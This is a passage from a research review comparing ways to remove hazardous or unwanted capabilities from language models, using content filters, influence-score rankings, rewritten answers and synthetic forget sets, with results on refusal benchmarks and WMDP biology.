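This experiment passes more of the checks than any other. The gradient filter also beat random removal, and the effect held across three seeds and three model families. The harmful requests came from a different dataset than the unsafe responses in the query. Scores for general knowledge, coding, maths and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

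The gradient filter also removed examples that nobody would have picked by their content, such as simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. The judge removed about 15.5% of each of three maths collections, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another. The researchers call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that such examples cause the harm.

The scores came from a single 0.6-billion-parameter model, yet the filtered dataset worked for larger models from other families. This seems to conflict with Ruis and colleagues' finding that document scores from two models were almost uncorrelated. A likely explanation for the difference is that discarding a fifth of a dataset needs only a rough ordering, while a narrow forget set depends on the very top of the ranking.

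Even so, the attack succeeded 30% to 41% of the time. The filter also targeted the model's tendency to comply rather than its knowledge, and a model that refuses more often can still contain all the knowledge it would need to comply.

### When deletion has little effect

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found much weaker effects. Luo, Wang and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples against 300 such questions, then deleted 2.5% of the data from one end of the ranking and retrained with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples ranked as helpful to abstention should have made the models abstain less, but the effects were unstable, no more reliable than those of random deletion, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Doubling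 the weight of the examples worked no better.

The same examples had a large effect when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the answers. The models abstained more when the new answers declined and less when the new answers complied, and both changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on safety refusals with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows its scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model.

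| Change to the training data | Top-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Delete the examples | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The ranking had therefore found examples that matter when their content is changed, although deleting them did almost nothing. Redundancy would explain both results. After a deletion, the model can still learn to refuse from the other 97.5% of the data, whereas rewritten answers train it to do the opposite. Redundancy may also explain why the gradient filter in *Follow the Gradient* worked better, since that filter removed eight times as large a share of the data.

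Luo and colleagues note that rewriting suits behaviours with a clear opposite, such as refusing and complying. Factual knowledge has no such opposite, so rewriting isn't a general substitute for a forget set. Training a model to decline questions about pathogens changes how it answers but may leave its knowledge intact.

### Forget sets chosen by content

The best result for a hazardous capability still comes from O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter, which uses no influence scores. It lowered accuracy on the robust biology questions without harming other abilities, and the models resisted relearning. None of the influence experiments above includes a comparable test of relearning.

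Whether the filter works may depend on how broad it is. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested narrow and broad sets of documents on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They identified facts that a model had learned between two early checkpoints, replaced the matching documents in the pretraining data from that interval, and retrained the model on the altered data from the earlier checkpoint.

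The narrow set contained every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Replacing those documents lowered accuracy on the facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. The broad set contained every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the documents. Replacing those lowered accuracy to what it would be if the model had learned nothing about the individual facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so even replacing the broad set affected mainly the targeted facts.

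Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest for each exam question. In the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on newly learned questions fell from 90% to 48% on SciQ, a science test, but only from 90% to 76% on MMLU. Replacing documents chosen by similarity of meaning had a smaller effect on every benchmark. Doubling the number of documents per question changed little in early trials, so documents ranked just below the cutoff don't explain the remaining accuracy.

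These interventions covered only 150 to 500 training steps. The model had already trained on earlier documents, which may account for some of the remaining accuracy. Removing the same kinds of documents from all of pretraining could have a larger effect.

Documents that mention only one half of a fact clearly matter as a group, which fits the partial matches in TrackStar's results. But no developer can discard 44% of the corpus to remove a few facts. The forget set could be much smaller if influence scores could identify the documents in the broad set that contribute most to the model's knowledge of those facts. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest using influence functions to choose the documents in their procedure, but they didn't test this.

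### Forget sets that the model never read

A developer who plans to alter the finished model may not need its training documents at all. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, compared four kinds of forget set for biology:

- the set that experts compiled for WMDP;
- a synthetic textbook, for which a language model listed subfields and topics, wrote chapters on them for readers from primary school to PhD level, and supplied the 20,000 longest sentences;
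- documents that a language model had selected by topic from two large pretraining corpora;
- key facts that a language model listed when given only a keyword.

They used each set with three unlearning methods on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table shows each set's average results over the six combinations of method and model. They measured general ability as the mean relative change on tests of maths, trivia and general knowledge.

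| Forget set | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | – |
| Expert set | 34% | −5% |
| Synthetic textbook | 38% | −9% |
| Filtered documents | 37% | −17% |
| Keyword facts | 54% | −4% |

The synthetic textbook removed about as much knowledge as the filtered documents and did half as much damage to the model. For cybersecurity, it did slightly better on average than even WMDP's expert set. In an experiment on the Harry Potter novels, synthetic chapters about the books even made a better forget set than excerpts from the books themselves.

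The accuracies may make unlearning look somewhat more effective than it is, because Zhu and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by its results on the same WMDP questions. But the comparison suggests that a forget set should cover the subject in many ways and contain little else, whether or not its documents caused the model's knowledge. A raw influence ranking could make a poor forget set, since it mixes relevant texts with answer patterns, lookalikes and podcast pages. Unlearning the top-ranked documents may also damage the model's knowledge of whatever else they contain.

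### Undoing documents and removing an ability

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate two goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers use "unlearning" for both. Untraining reverses the effect of particular documents, while unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour that those documents represent.

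Let $A(D)$ be the model that results from training on data $D$, let $F$ be the forget set, and let $F_{\text{full}}$ be all the documents in $D$ that show the behaviour. The two goals are to produce a model that is nearly indistinguishable from

$$A(D\setminus F)\ \text{ for untraining}, \qquad A(D\setminus F_{\text{full}})\ \text{ for unlearning}$$

Untraining and unlearning are the same when the forget set $F$ contains every document that shows the behaviour. The usual formal definition of unlearning takes the forget set as given, so by this distinction it describes untraining.

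Suppose a corpus has many pictures of circles, and the forget set contains two of them. A model perfectly untrained on those two still recognises circles, because it can learn about them from the rest. This is a success for untraining, which aims only to undo the effect of the two pictures, but it would be a failure for unlearning.

Each goal needs a different kind of forget set. Filtering and retraining can only untrain, so the developer has to find nearly all the documents that sustain the ability. If the set is incomplete, the ability can survive even after the set is perfectly removed. Influence scores are most useful here because they estimate which documents matter. Unlearning can work from a representative sample, like the synthetic textbook, but the algorithm has to generalise from that sample to the whole ability and no further. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a partial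 set doesn't determine which behaviour to remove. A few hundred virology papers, for example, could represent dangerous virology, all virology or academic prose.

They also concede that in practice a developer may be unable to specify $F_{\text{full}}$. The removal experiments suggest that documents can support the behaviour without showing it, as the pages that mention only half of a fact did. $F_{\text{full}}$ contains only documents that show the behaviour, so a model trained without it might keep part of the ability. To eliminate the ability, the developer has to define the forget set by the effect of removing it, which only retraining can confirm.

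### Combining influence with content

A topic filter misses documents that teach the skill under another subject and discards many that teach nothing dangerous. An influence ranking can avoid both errors, but it also picks up documents that only match the pattern of the answers or superficially resemble relevant ones, and it can miss a text that exists in many versions.

The two kinds of list can also have little in common. In the experiment on 50 facts, the most effective selection in the table contained an average of 27% of each fact's annotated sources, while BM25's contained 76%. The researchers didn't test whether removing both lists together would cut accuracy by more than 44 points.

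For a hazardous capability, it makes sense to filter by content first, because filtering already has good evidence behind it and takes far less computation. The developer can then use influence to look for what the filter missed:

1. Apply a broad topic filter and train a small model on the remaining documents.
2. Test which parts of the capability are left, and build the query from questions that this model still answers correctly.
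3. Score the remaining documents on this model. The filter has already removed the obvious texts, so the ranking should consist mainly of other sources of the skill, along with answer patterns and noise.
4. Score the top documents against control prompts that have the same format but don't need the skill, and drop those that score just as high.
5. Remove the rest, retrain, and test the model on unseen questions and on relearning.

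Influence estimates can also help the developer avoid filtering out useful documents unnecessarily. If a group of filtered documents has almost no estimated influence on the capability but is useful for ordinary biology, the developer might put it back. This is riskier than adding documents to the forget set, because redundant documents that matter only as a group also tend to have low scores. The developer should put back whole groups and retrain to check that the capability doesn't return.

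To test whether adding influential documents to the forget set is worth the extra work, a developer would need to retrain three kinds of model. All three are trained without the documents the filter selects. The second kind is also trained without the influential additions, and the third without an equal number of random documents on related subjects. If removing the influential additions lowers accuracy on unseen questions no more than removing the random documents does, the developer can use the filter alone.
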